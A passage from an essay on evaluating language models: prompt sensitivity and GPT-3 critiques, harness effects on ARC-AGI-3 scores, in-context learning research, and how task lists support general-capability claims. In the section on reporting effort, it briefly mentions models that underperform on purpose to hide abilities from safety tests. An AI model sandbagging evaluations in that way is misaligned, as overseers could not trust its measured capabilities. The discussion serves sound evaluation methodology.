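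Lacker showed what users got from the prompt OpenAI gave them, while better prompts, such as Cammarata's, showed that the model could do more. According to a comment under the forum post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, OpenAI's standard question-answering prompt later began using "Unknown" in the same way that Cammarata's used "yo be real".

### Whether any failure can count

Gwern's maxim can be turned into an argument that no test could ever show a model to lack an ability:

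1. A model has an ability if at least one prompt gets it to do the task.
2. Nobody can try every prompt.
3. Therefore, no number of failures can show that a model lacks the ability.

The first premise is too generous as it stands, because a prompt can contain the answer and a lucky guess can look like a success. Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice problem right after they reworded it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. Random guessing would succeed on that question half the time. A model that always chose "safe" would also succeed, and the article doesn't report testing the reworded prompt with bleach. To show an ability, a prompt has to work on new items that its author didn't use while writing it, including items with a different right answer.

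The second premise is true, but it supports the conclusion only if "show" means "prove beyond doubt". Medical researchers can't test a drug on every possible patient either, and they still gather good evidence that some drugs don't work. Evidence against an ability can build up in the same way. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that the model has the ability. If it does, let e be the chance that one attempt finds a prompt that brings it out. After n independent attempts have all failed, the probability that the model has the ability is

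p(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − e)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The table starts from p = 50%.

| Chance that one attempt would find a working prompt | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | About 1 in a million |

How much a failure counts depends on how hard someone tried to get the model to succeed. A single failure with the first prompt that came to mind hardly changes the estimate of what the model can do, but five failures by someone who is good at writing prompts change it a great deal. Gwern asked critics to check the prompt and settings, try several approaches and look at where an answer goes wrong before concluding that a model can't do something.

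Outsiders can't easily judge how hard researchers tried, and attempts are rarely independent. If twenty wordings all run letters together in the same tokens, they share a fault, and we may learn little more from them than from one attempt. Researchers can also overestimate how thorough they have been. None of the wordings that Brown and colleagues tried for WiC, a test of word meanings, got GPT-3 above chance, but Gwern reports that it later scored above 70% with better prompts.

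The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can show more about a failure than the wrong answer alone. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, which means deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones. The probabilities of the two answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added. If GPT-3 had partly learned the rule, the right answer should have become slightly more likely, even if it didn't come first. The equal probabilities are decent evidence that GPT-3 was learning nothing from this kind of prompt.

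### A model that needs an expert

Marcus and Davis expected their critics to find better prompts, so they argued in MIT Technology Review that nobody can tell beforehand which wording will produce a correct answer. They could recognize the reworded grape juice prompt's answer as correct only because they already knew that grape juice is safe. Someone who needed to know whether a mixture was dangerous would have had opposite answers from two prompts and no way to choose between them.

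Unreliable answers are a good reason not to depend on GPT-3, but they don't show that the model lacked the knowledge. Marcus and Davis went further and argued that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world. If they were right, its answers would be unreliable, but they would also be unreliable if the model had learned the facts and retrieved them only in some contexts.

Any judgement of how useful a model is should count the effort of finding a prompt. A commenter on Hacker News thought that Marcus and Davis hadn't made an honest effort to get GPT-3 to work, but added that a fair assessment should also count the effort and intelligence needed to do so. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had worked with machine learning, doubted that few-shot prompting would save much work. In his experience, spending a few days preparing labelled data for the exact task gave better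 results than anything he could do without it, and searching for the right prompt also takes time.

How much the effort of finding a good prompt matters depends on the use. A company that runs one prompt a million times can pay an expert to write and test it, but a person with a single question can't, so the plain prompt is the fairer test of what that person will get. If the concern is misuse, the relevant result is what a determined expert could get out of the model, however long it takes to find the prompt.

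### One model with two scores

The same dispute returned in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, this time mostly about software settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

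OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since a player who forgets every plan after each move will struggle with any long game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that leaving out companies' own settings keeps the comparison between models fair.

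By September, ARC Prize was running two setups, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter.

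In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists this score without naming the setup, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it came with an adapter. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The choice of setup even changes which model comes first:

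| Model | Standard setup | Score on ARC Prize's results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's higher score is so far above the standard one that it presumably also comes from an adapter.

The 99.9% is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve the games, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took the earlier gap as a reason to doubt it. The adapter contains no solutions to the games. It lets the model keep and reuse its own work, and a weaker model gains less from this, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% suggests. (The two scores come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize says the public ones are harder.) The standard score is evidence of how much GPT-6 Astra depends on having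 suitable software around it, which matters to anyone who plans to use different software.

A harness can give a model more than memory. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and execute code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results from this setup as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

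### How testers report their effort

If the weight of a failure depends on how hard testers tried to get the model to succeed, they have to publish what they tried. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize releases its test software and the settings for each model, labels results by harness, and publishes replays of the games. It normally gives models no extra tools and says it will declare any exceptions. A reader who thinks a setting held a model back can look it up and run the public games with a different one, as OpenAI did.

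The policy also caps the cost of each run at $10,000, and each score comes from a single run. A cap makes a failure easier to interpret, because readers know how much computing the model had before the testers gave up. However, all twelve runs in ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791, and neither the report nor the policy explains why. Single runs also leave some results unclear. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". With only one run at each setting, readers can't tell how much of that difference was chance.

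For a test that depends on prompts, a useful report would give not only the money spent but also the number of wordings tried, the hours spent on them and the labelled data used to choose among them. Limited access also restricts how much testing people can do. Marcus and Davis wrote that they ran fewer tests than they wanted because they were working through a colleague. Six years later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had again seen a new model early and sceptics hadn't. He called the robustness of its new abilities the key question.

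Fine-tuning can test for an ability without relying on the right prompt. Testers train the model further on a modest number of solved examples, then test it on the task again. If a little training greatly improves performance, the model probably already had the ability and the prompts failed to bring it out. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence of a real inability than failed prompts alone. The result is only a rough upper limit, because training may teach the model something new, and badly chosen training may miss an ability just as a bad prompt does. In June 2020 OpenAI's API didn't allow fine-tuning, so the first outside critics of GPT-3 couldn't use this test. Models that underperform on purpose are harder to test, because extra effort may not reveal what they can do.

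When testers use a model's failure as evidence that it is safe, they can add a margin for what they may have missed. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that can score 30% on a test of some dangerous skill. If a model's scores followed the same pattern as GPT-5.6 Sol's on the puzzle games, it would score 13.3% on a first test and get no extra safeguards, although changing two settings would raise its score to 38.3%. To allow for a threefold error like this, the developer would have to require the safeguards at a measured score of 10%. Some models that could never reach 30% would then get them too.

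## What the examples in the prompt contribute

Worked examples often turned GPT-3's failures into successes, but the scores alone don't show whether the model learned anything from them.

Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation of GPT-3 that it was unclear whether the model learns new tasks from the examples in the prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. They described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, it contains the same task in another format, or a general task such as question answering that the model has to adapt to a particular style. At the far end, the model learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. They thought GPT-3's place on this range might vary by task. In their view, it must have learned to translate in training, but unscrambling words and using invented words seemed especially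 likely to be skills it learned from the prompt.

Researchers now call the two ends of the range task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in training. In task learning, it uses them to work out a new rule for turning inputs into outputs.

### An early objection

nostalgebraist questioned the word "learning" in late May 2020, just after the GPT-3 paper came out. If a model learns from examples, its score should keep rising as the prompt gets more of them. Most of the paper's graphs showed the effect of model size, and he found only two that showed the effect of the number of examples. In the one for SuperGLUE, the score rose with the first example and was almost flat after that.

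He thought arithmetic was an especially poor test, and asked what a model could learn from a fiftieth solved sum that it hadn't learned from the first 49. If GPT-3 had learned real addition from its training text, it shouldn't need 50 examples to interpret "+" in the usual way. The examples would matter a lot if GPT-3 could learn any formal system from a prompt, including fake arithmetics in which "+" means something else. That would be a remarkable ability, and he doubted that GPT-3 had it.

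GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition kept rising as examples were added beyond the first, but it may not have been learning to add from them. The web contains many wrong sums, and 50 correct ones in a row make it more likely that the next answer in the text is also correct.

nostalgebraist was more impressed by the test with invented words, and puzzled that the researchers had tried it only a handful of times while running some 40 less interesting tasks at full scale.

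### Recognising a task as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. In their account, a model behaves as if it starts with a probability for each task it knows and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it reads the examples:

P(task | examples) = P(examples | task) × P(task) ÷ the sum of the same product over all tasks

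It then averages the answers that the different tasks would give, weighted by how probable each task now is:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a prompt consists of lines with a word, an arrow and another word, and the model knows two tasks that fit. Before any example, "pluralise" has a probability of 0.9 and "translate into French" 0.1. The first example is "dog → chien". A text that pluralises words would continue "dog →" with "chien" with a probability of only 0.001, and a text that translates them would do so with a probability of 0.5. The new probability of "translate" is

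0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.05 ÷ 0.0509 = 0.98

Little uncertainty remains after one example. A second with the same likelihoods would raise the probability to 0.99996, which would hardly change the answers. This is the flat curve that nostalgebraist noticed, and it also fits GPT-3's Romanian-to-English translation, where nearly all the gain came from the first example. The example did not teach the model any French, since the 0.5 came from training.

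Recognition also has a limit under this formula, because no number of examples can raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. Xie and colleagues therefore had to assume that the model had learned the task in the prompt.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to use examples in a prompt because real documents stick to a theme. A Wikipedia biography typically gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well has to work out what kind of text it is reading. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is an odd text, because no biography jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of language, the predictions still approach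 the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the task than the unnatural joins between examples obscure.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" reports experiments on small models trained on 1,000 artificial documents, each of which followed one of five hidden patterns. The models did better when the prompt contained more examples and when the examples were longer. Changing the order of the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings a prompt without examples did better than one with a few. GPT-3 had shown both oddities. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed patterns other than those five.

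These experiments show that recognition alone can produce much of what people saw in GPT-3, but the researchers built the artificial data to suit the theory, so GPT-3 itself may have worked differently. The theory also covers only the training data, so it can't explain why a 16-layer model used examples better than a 12-layer one (85% versus 81%) when both predicted ordinary text equally well.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later versions of the Bayesian account with looser assumptions. Other researchers dispute the account. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study in which language models violated the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, a learner can't expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction before it sees new data. Models may therefore identify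 tasks without following Bayes' rule exactly.

### A better prompt instead of examples

If examples only identify a task, a clear enough description should work as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation. Their simplest prompt contained only "French:", the sentence to translate, and "English:". In another, they wrote that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase. The table shows BLEU scores for Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 in OpenAI's API.

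| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Both new prompts did better with no examples than the original format did with ten. Adding one example to the colon prompt made the translations worse, because the model sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing story and mixed its content into the translation. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that few-shot prompts often work by "task location", their term for recognition, and that the GPT-3 paper had underestimated what the model could do without examples.

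The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The experiment covered only one language pair, and the 64-example prompt, for which OpenAI had published a score of 38.3, couldn't be run. That score is for the 13-billion-parameter model, which the paper takes to be Curie. Others have estimated that Curie has 6.7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's 64-example score for that size is 36.4. In either case, the best zero-shot prompt came close to the published few-shot score without reaching it. Translation is also the task for which recognition was already the most plausible explanation.

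### Changing the labels

Classification allows a more direct test, because researchers can keep the examples and change only their labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on a range of tasks hardly fell. The examples must have helped in some other way, for instance by showing the format, the available labels and the kind of text to expect. This fits the result of Agrawal and colleagues' medical test, where the wrong example helped as much as the right one.

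Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have followed one. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models consistent rules that differed from the usual one. In one set-up they flipped all the labels, so that favourable reviews were "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". In another they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". They always scored the answers against the original, unflipped meaning. With two labels, the two explanations predict different results:

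| Labels in the examples | Accuracy if the model only recognises the task | Accuracy if it follows the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Flipped | High | Far below 50% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | About 50% | High |

With 16 examples per label, text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had ignored the flipped labels, its accuracy would have stayed at 90.3%, and if it had reversed every answer to match them, its accuracy would have dropped to 9.7%. The actual drop was about 84% of the drop that a full reversal would have caused.

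The original GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance and no further. The examples did affect its answers, since a model that ignored the labels would have kept its accuracy. But they only disrupted what it had learned in training, without replacing it.

The large models also did well when the labels were "foo" and "bar". On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller Codex models did no better than chance with such labels, while the largest scored above 80%. This is a modest kind of task learning, because a model that already distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to learn which group "foo" stands for. Wei and colleagues also tested something closer to a new task, separating groups of numbers by a linear rule, and the largest could do this too.

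Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at using unrelated labels, by 9.6% for the smallest model, but worse at following flipped ones. Before tuning, the largest PaLM's accuracy, scored against the correct labels, dropped to 31% when the examples had flipped labels, whereas none of the tuned versions fell below chance. It may therefore be hard to get today's instruction-tuned models to use an ordinary word in an unusual sense through examples alone.

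Jane Pan and colleagues (2023) measured the two effects separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using random labels for recognition and abstract symbols for learning. Recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more examples, whereas learning improved with both. Min and colleagues' result may therefore hold mainly for smaller models and short prompts.

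### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that use the examples. Most language models consist of layers, and each layer has components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them are induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions an invented firm, "Zorvak Industries", and later uses the word "Zorvak" again. Treating each word as one token, the simplest version works like this:

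1. At "Industries", a head in an early layer records that the previous token was "Zorvak".
2. At the second "Zorvak", a head in a later layer looks for a position with that record and finds "Industries".
3. The later head copies what it found, which makes "Industries" more likely as the next token.

The model can copy a name that never occurred in training. It learned how to copy during training but gets the name from the prompt, so even this simple mechanism isn't clearly either recognition or learning.

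Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form during a short phase of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. In small models, disabling the heads made in-context learning worse. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happen together. Exact copying can't translate a new word, so few-shot prompting must also involve looser matching or other mechanisms.

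A function vector is a list of numbers that can take the place of the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) extracted such vectors in four steps:

1. They ran a model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
2. They identified the attention heads with the most influence on the right answer.
3. They averaged each head's output at the end of the prompts and added the averages together.
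4. They added the resulting vector to the model's internal state while it processed a new word with no examples, and the model then tended to do the task.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this vector with a task vector, which is the model's whole internal state at the last token of a few-shot prompt. For a task such as mapping "apple" to "red", both kinds of vector represent the link between inputs and outputs.

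Function vectors fit well with the idea that examples help the model recognize a task it already knows. If one vector made from other prompts can replace the examples, it works much like the name of a task, and the model must get the answers, such as the opposites of words, from its weights. But function vectors don't rule out learning from the examples, because a model could also compress a new rule into a vector.

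### Tasks that training could not have covered

The best way to test whether a model learns from examples is to give it a task it cannot have seen in training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie* by restricting the training text. Their 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no programming languages. They gave models trained on such text a few random Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval. Each model had 100 tries at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one try succeeded.

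The models trained on old text solved some of the programming problems, and larger ones solved more. Models with the same design that had trained on the web did far better. Every correct solution from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to code in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. talkie, one of the old-text models, wrote the decoder by copying the encoding line and changing one plus sign to a minus.

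Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 tries, a model that copies nearby code with small changes would sometimes make the right change by chance. Some later text also got past their filter, since talkie has information about the New Deal and the United Nations. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can learn a little from a prompt when its training has given it almost no help, though much less than GPT-3's successors can after training on millions of programs.

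Matsutani and colleagues invented new facts rather than new training text. In their main puzzle, 16 fruits are arranged in a four-by-four grid that the prompt never mentions. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits, with repeats, in the order of a random walk that moves to a neighbouring square at each step. It then gives pairs such as "lime" and "cucumber", where the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first, and asks for the partner of another fruit. Every puzzle places the fruits differently, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

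Earlier researchers had found that models failed at such puzzles. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete solved puzzles in the prompt before the puzzle the model had to solve, and accuracy rose for every model they tried. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, even though it had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

Part of this gain comes from guessing by elimination. The six pairs in a puzzle use up 12 of the 16 fruits, and the question names a 13th. In one puzzle, which asks for the partner of "prune", only apple, olive and raspberry remain, so a model that rules out the used fruits has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The researchers measured this effect by shuffling the walk, which destroys the information about the grid but still allows elimination. The small Qwen3 models did almost as well with a shuffled walk as with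 a real one. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk, so they were using the grid.

In another test, the researchers kept the walks in the solved puzzles but replaced the answers with random fruits, and the Qwen3 models' accuracy dropped a lot. Min and colleagues had found that random answers lowered accuracy only slightly, but their tasks were familiar to the models. Correct answers seem to matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

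Matsutani and colleagues examined the internal states of smaller models and found that they represented the grid equally well with no solved puzzles and with 32. The solved puzzles didn't teach the models where the fruits were, but made them rely more on their representation of the grid when they answered. The models therefore learned new facts from the prompt, and the solved puzzles mainly led them to use those facts.

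### When examples help current models

A strong model can recognise a familiar task from a clear instruction, so examples add little. In *TextReasoningBench*, four examples made GPT-5.2 only slightly more accurate at classification. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) found more varied results when five smaller or older models sorted 200 news articles into four topics. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

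| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The smallest Llama did much better with one example than with none, while the two larger ones did best with none. The choice of examples may explain some of the larger models' decline. A prompt with one or two examples covers at most two of the four topics, and Zhao and colleagues had shown that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B recovered somewhat once there were enough examples to cover every topic, but Llama 4 Scout didn't. Dwivedi and Soni always grouped the examples by topic, so their results can't separate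 the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their order.

The study also shows how a scoring error can be mistaken for an effect of examples. The first version of the scoring software failed to recognise many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, such as those that put the topic in a sentence. Fixing the software roughly tripled one of the model's scores. The table uses the corrected scores.

Adding more examples can also hurt performance, as it did for several models in Tang and colleagues' tests on software requirements. Six of the seven models did best with examples that shared distinctive words with the new item. The exception, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, either guessed or gave every item the same label after about 20 examples.

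Examples are most useful when the user wants something the model can't predict, such as the command `send-msg` in OpenAI's gallery or a company's own categories. Even then, the model may need only a small part of each example. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tested six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters with a long worked example of an unusual format, which restates a programming request as numbered conditions joined by logical symbols. The study's software deleted pieces of the example and restored any piece whose removal changed the logic of the model's output.

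On average, the software could delete 65% of the characters, from 38% in one run of a Mistral model to 87% in one run of Llama 3.3 70B. It mostly kept the names of the conditions and the logical expressions and deleted most of the ordinary prose. The software checked each cut against only two test inputs, so a prompt this short might fail on others. But the pattern fits a model that needs the example for its layout and can already do the rest of the task without it.

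### Sorting the tasks

The table orders the main tasks people tried with GPT-3 from those that seem to rely most on recognition to those that seem to need the most learning from the prompt. The order is a judgement based on the experiments above and GPT-3's scores, and several rows could change places.

| Task | What the model brings from training | What the prompt can add |
|---|---|---|
| Translating between human languages | Words and grammar of both languages | Which language to write |
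| Translating or writing ordinary code | The programming languages and common patterns | Names and style of a particular project |
| Summarising | How to condense a text | Length, style and bad habits of the examples |
| Arithmetic | Some method of calculating | Layout, and a sign that the answers are correct |
| Classifying with familiar labels | The difference between the categories | The list of labels and how common they are |
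| Extracting data and converting formats | How to find names, dates and amounts | Order of the fields, separators, private commands |
| Classifying with arbitrary labels | The difference between the categories | What each label stands for |
| Unscrambling words | Spelling and common words | How the letters were moved |
| Using an invented word | Grammar and related ideas | The meaning of the word |

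Most of the useful applications of GPT-3 are in the upper part of the table. The demos are therefore less surprising as evidence of learning but no less useful, since an English translation of a French menu helps the person reading it regardless of when the model learned French.

Among Brown and colleagues' tests, the scrambled-word tasks are the strongest evidence that GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt. In most of these tasks, 100 examples helped much more than one did. If GPT-3 had only needed to identify the task, the instruction and a few examples should have been enough. But web pages contain many word puzzles, so the extra examples may have helped it recognise an unusual kind. In contrast, the rule for reversing words is easy to recognise, but GPT-3 couldn't carry it out.

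Using an invented word in a sentence comes last because only the prompt can supply the word's meaning. The prompt does this with a definition, and the worked example shows only that a sentence should follow. GPT-3 is learning from the prompt here, but the few-shot format contributes little.

Arithmetic is the hardest case to settle from the scores, because GPT-3's training text was full of real addition and the model could have recognised the task without learning it from the examples. nostalgebraist's fake arithmetics suggest a better test. Suppose the examples are "7 + 5 = 13" and "2 + 9 = 12", so that the plus sign means "add the numbers and then add one". A model that only recognises addition would answer "48 + 76" with 124 instead of 125, the answer that follows from the examples. The GPT-3 paper does not include such a test, and the public can no longer run one on the original model.

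## From many tasks to a claim of general capability

People often treat a list of things GPT-3 could do as evidence of something that isn't on the list, a general ability that would carry over to other tasks. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model does many tasks.
2. The tasks are varied.
3. Nobody built the model for any one of them.
4. Therefore it has a general ability, which will extend to tasks that nobody has tried.

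OpenAI was more cautious in its launch post for the API and only invited people to try virtually any English-language task. Even if the three premises are true, they make the conclusion probable at best. How probable depends on how people count tasks, who picks them, and what it means to build a model for a task.

### Counting tasks

OpenAI's gallery had 48 entries, but four pairs covered the same task, leaving 44 different tasks, which OpenAI sorted into seven kinds. The count could also be higher. One entry translates a sentence into French, Spanish and Japanese, and it could reasonably count as three tasks, since GPT-3 was much better at writing French than Romanian and success in one language is therefore weak evidence about another.

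For the argument, the important thing is how much each success adds to the ones before it. If a model can classify the sentiment of tweets with one prompt, a second prompt for the same job adds little. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they correct for it with a formula:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

A list of n tasks, with m of each kind, provides about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) unrelated tasks, where r is the correlation between results on two tasks of the same kind. Suppose a list has 48 tasks, six each of eight kinds, and r is 0.5. The list is then equivalent to 48 ÷ 3.5, or about 14, unrelated tasks. Nobody has measured r for the tasks GPT-3 was shown to do, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

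The way people count tasks also changes any average score. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and 32.1 on the five scrambled-word tasks with 100 examples. The same 13 results give very different overall averages:

| How the tests count | Average |
|---|---|
| SuperGLUE as eight tasks, scrambled words as one | 67.4 |
| SuperGLUE as eight tasks, scrambled words as five | 56.5 |
| Each group as one task | 51.9 |
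| SuperGLUE as one task, scrambled words as five | 38.7 |

Brown and colleagues had good reason to warn that their average score across 42 benchmarks is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

An average also gives a point on one test the same weight as a point on any other. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff's objection that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99%. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

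If that is right, even which of two models has the higher average can depend on the scale. Suppose model A gets 99% on one test and 50% on another, while model B gets 80% and 75%. B has the higher average, 77.5% against 74.5%. But if you count right answers per wrong answer, A scores 99 and 1 while B scores 4 and 3, so A has the higher average, 50 against 3.5.

### Who picks the tasks

We can't use the gallery to estimate how often a model fails at text tasks in general, because OpenAI picked the entries and nobody has a complete list of text tasks to draw from. If we could draw 48 tasks at random from everything people want done with text, and a model succeeded at all of them, we could be about 95% confident that it fails at no more than 6% of such tasks. A model with a higher failure rate would have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding at all 48 (0.94⁴⁸).

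Benchmarks have a similar weakness. Raji and colleagues studied how researchers assembled GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), the predecessor of SuperGLUE, and call such collections of tasks "samples of convenience". GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, got about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down mostly on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and whether existing systems already scored too well. Half of the resulting tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another or making similar inferences. None systematically tests negation or what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

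"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares benchmarks of general capability to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that adding more tasks wouldn't make a benchmark general, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular time, place and language. It favours benchmarks for specific practical tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for studying broader behaviour.

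This goes further than their evidence supports. A poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions if the pollsters choose them at random, so a finite test can still support general conclusions. The more serious problem with GLUE is that nobody can say what larger set of tasks its scores apply to. That still undermines many claims based on such scores. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE has eight tasks, all in English, and half of them are question answering.

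Raji and colleagues accept that a high score on a collection of tasks can show that a model generalises across those tasks. Even in this sense, GPT-3's generalisation was uneven, since its SuperGLUE average included a score no better than chance on word meanings.

### Breadth without training for each task

The main reason to take GPT-3's breadth seriously is how it was trained. Earlier multitask models, such as McCann and colleagues' ten-task model, were trained on each task they performed, so their success showed little about whether they could do other tasks. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and nobody chose its training data to teach it to unscramble words or use a made-up word such as "whatpu" in a sentence.

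As Brown and colleagues used more computing power to train their models, the models' errors in predicting ordinary text fell along a smooth curve. They considered whether the models were only learning quirks of the training text. If so, scores on other tasks should have stayed flat, but they rose on a wide range of tasks. A single kind of training therefore improved many abilities at once, as we would expect if the models were gaining general ability.

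However, "nobody built it for this task" is true only in a limited sense. Predicting web text had trained GPT-3 on many of the listed tasks, even though nobody had assigned them. Researchers also chose prompts for particular tasks. The claim is even less true of the instruction-tuned models behind OpenAI's later gallery.

The results better support the narrower conclusion that GPT-3's ability extended to new tasks resembling things people often write on the web, and much less reliably to other tasks. Someone who accepted the argument for general capability in the summer of 2020 would have correctly predicted that GPT-3 could write decent summaries when given examples, although its makers hadn't published a test of summarising. But the same person would probably have expected it to handle words spelled backwards, and it got only 0.4% of those right.

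### Longer lists: BIG-bench and HELM

In 2022, researchers published two large collections of tests that improved on the demo list in different ways.

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) describes BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks contributed by about 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks range from linguistics and biology to chess and social bias. In one, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, the reverse of an entry in OpenAI's gallery. Every task has a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, and human raters also attempted the tasks. Larger models did better overall, but they still scored poorly compared with the raters.

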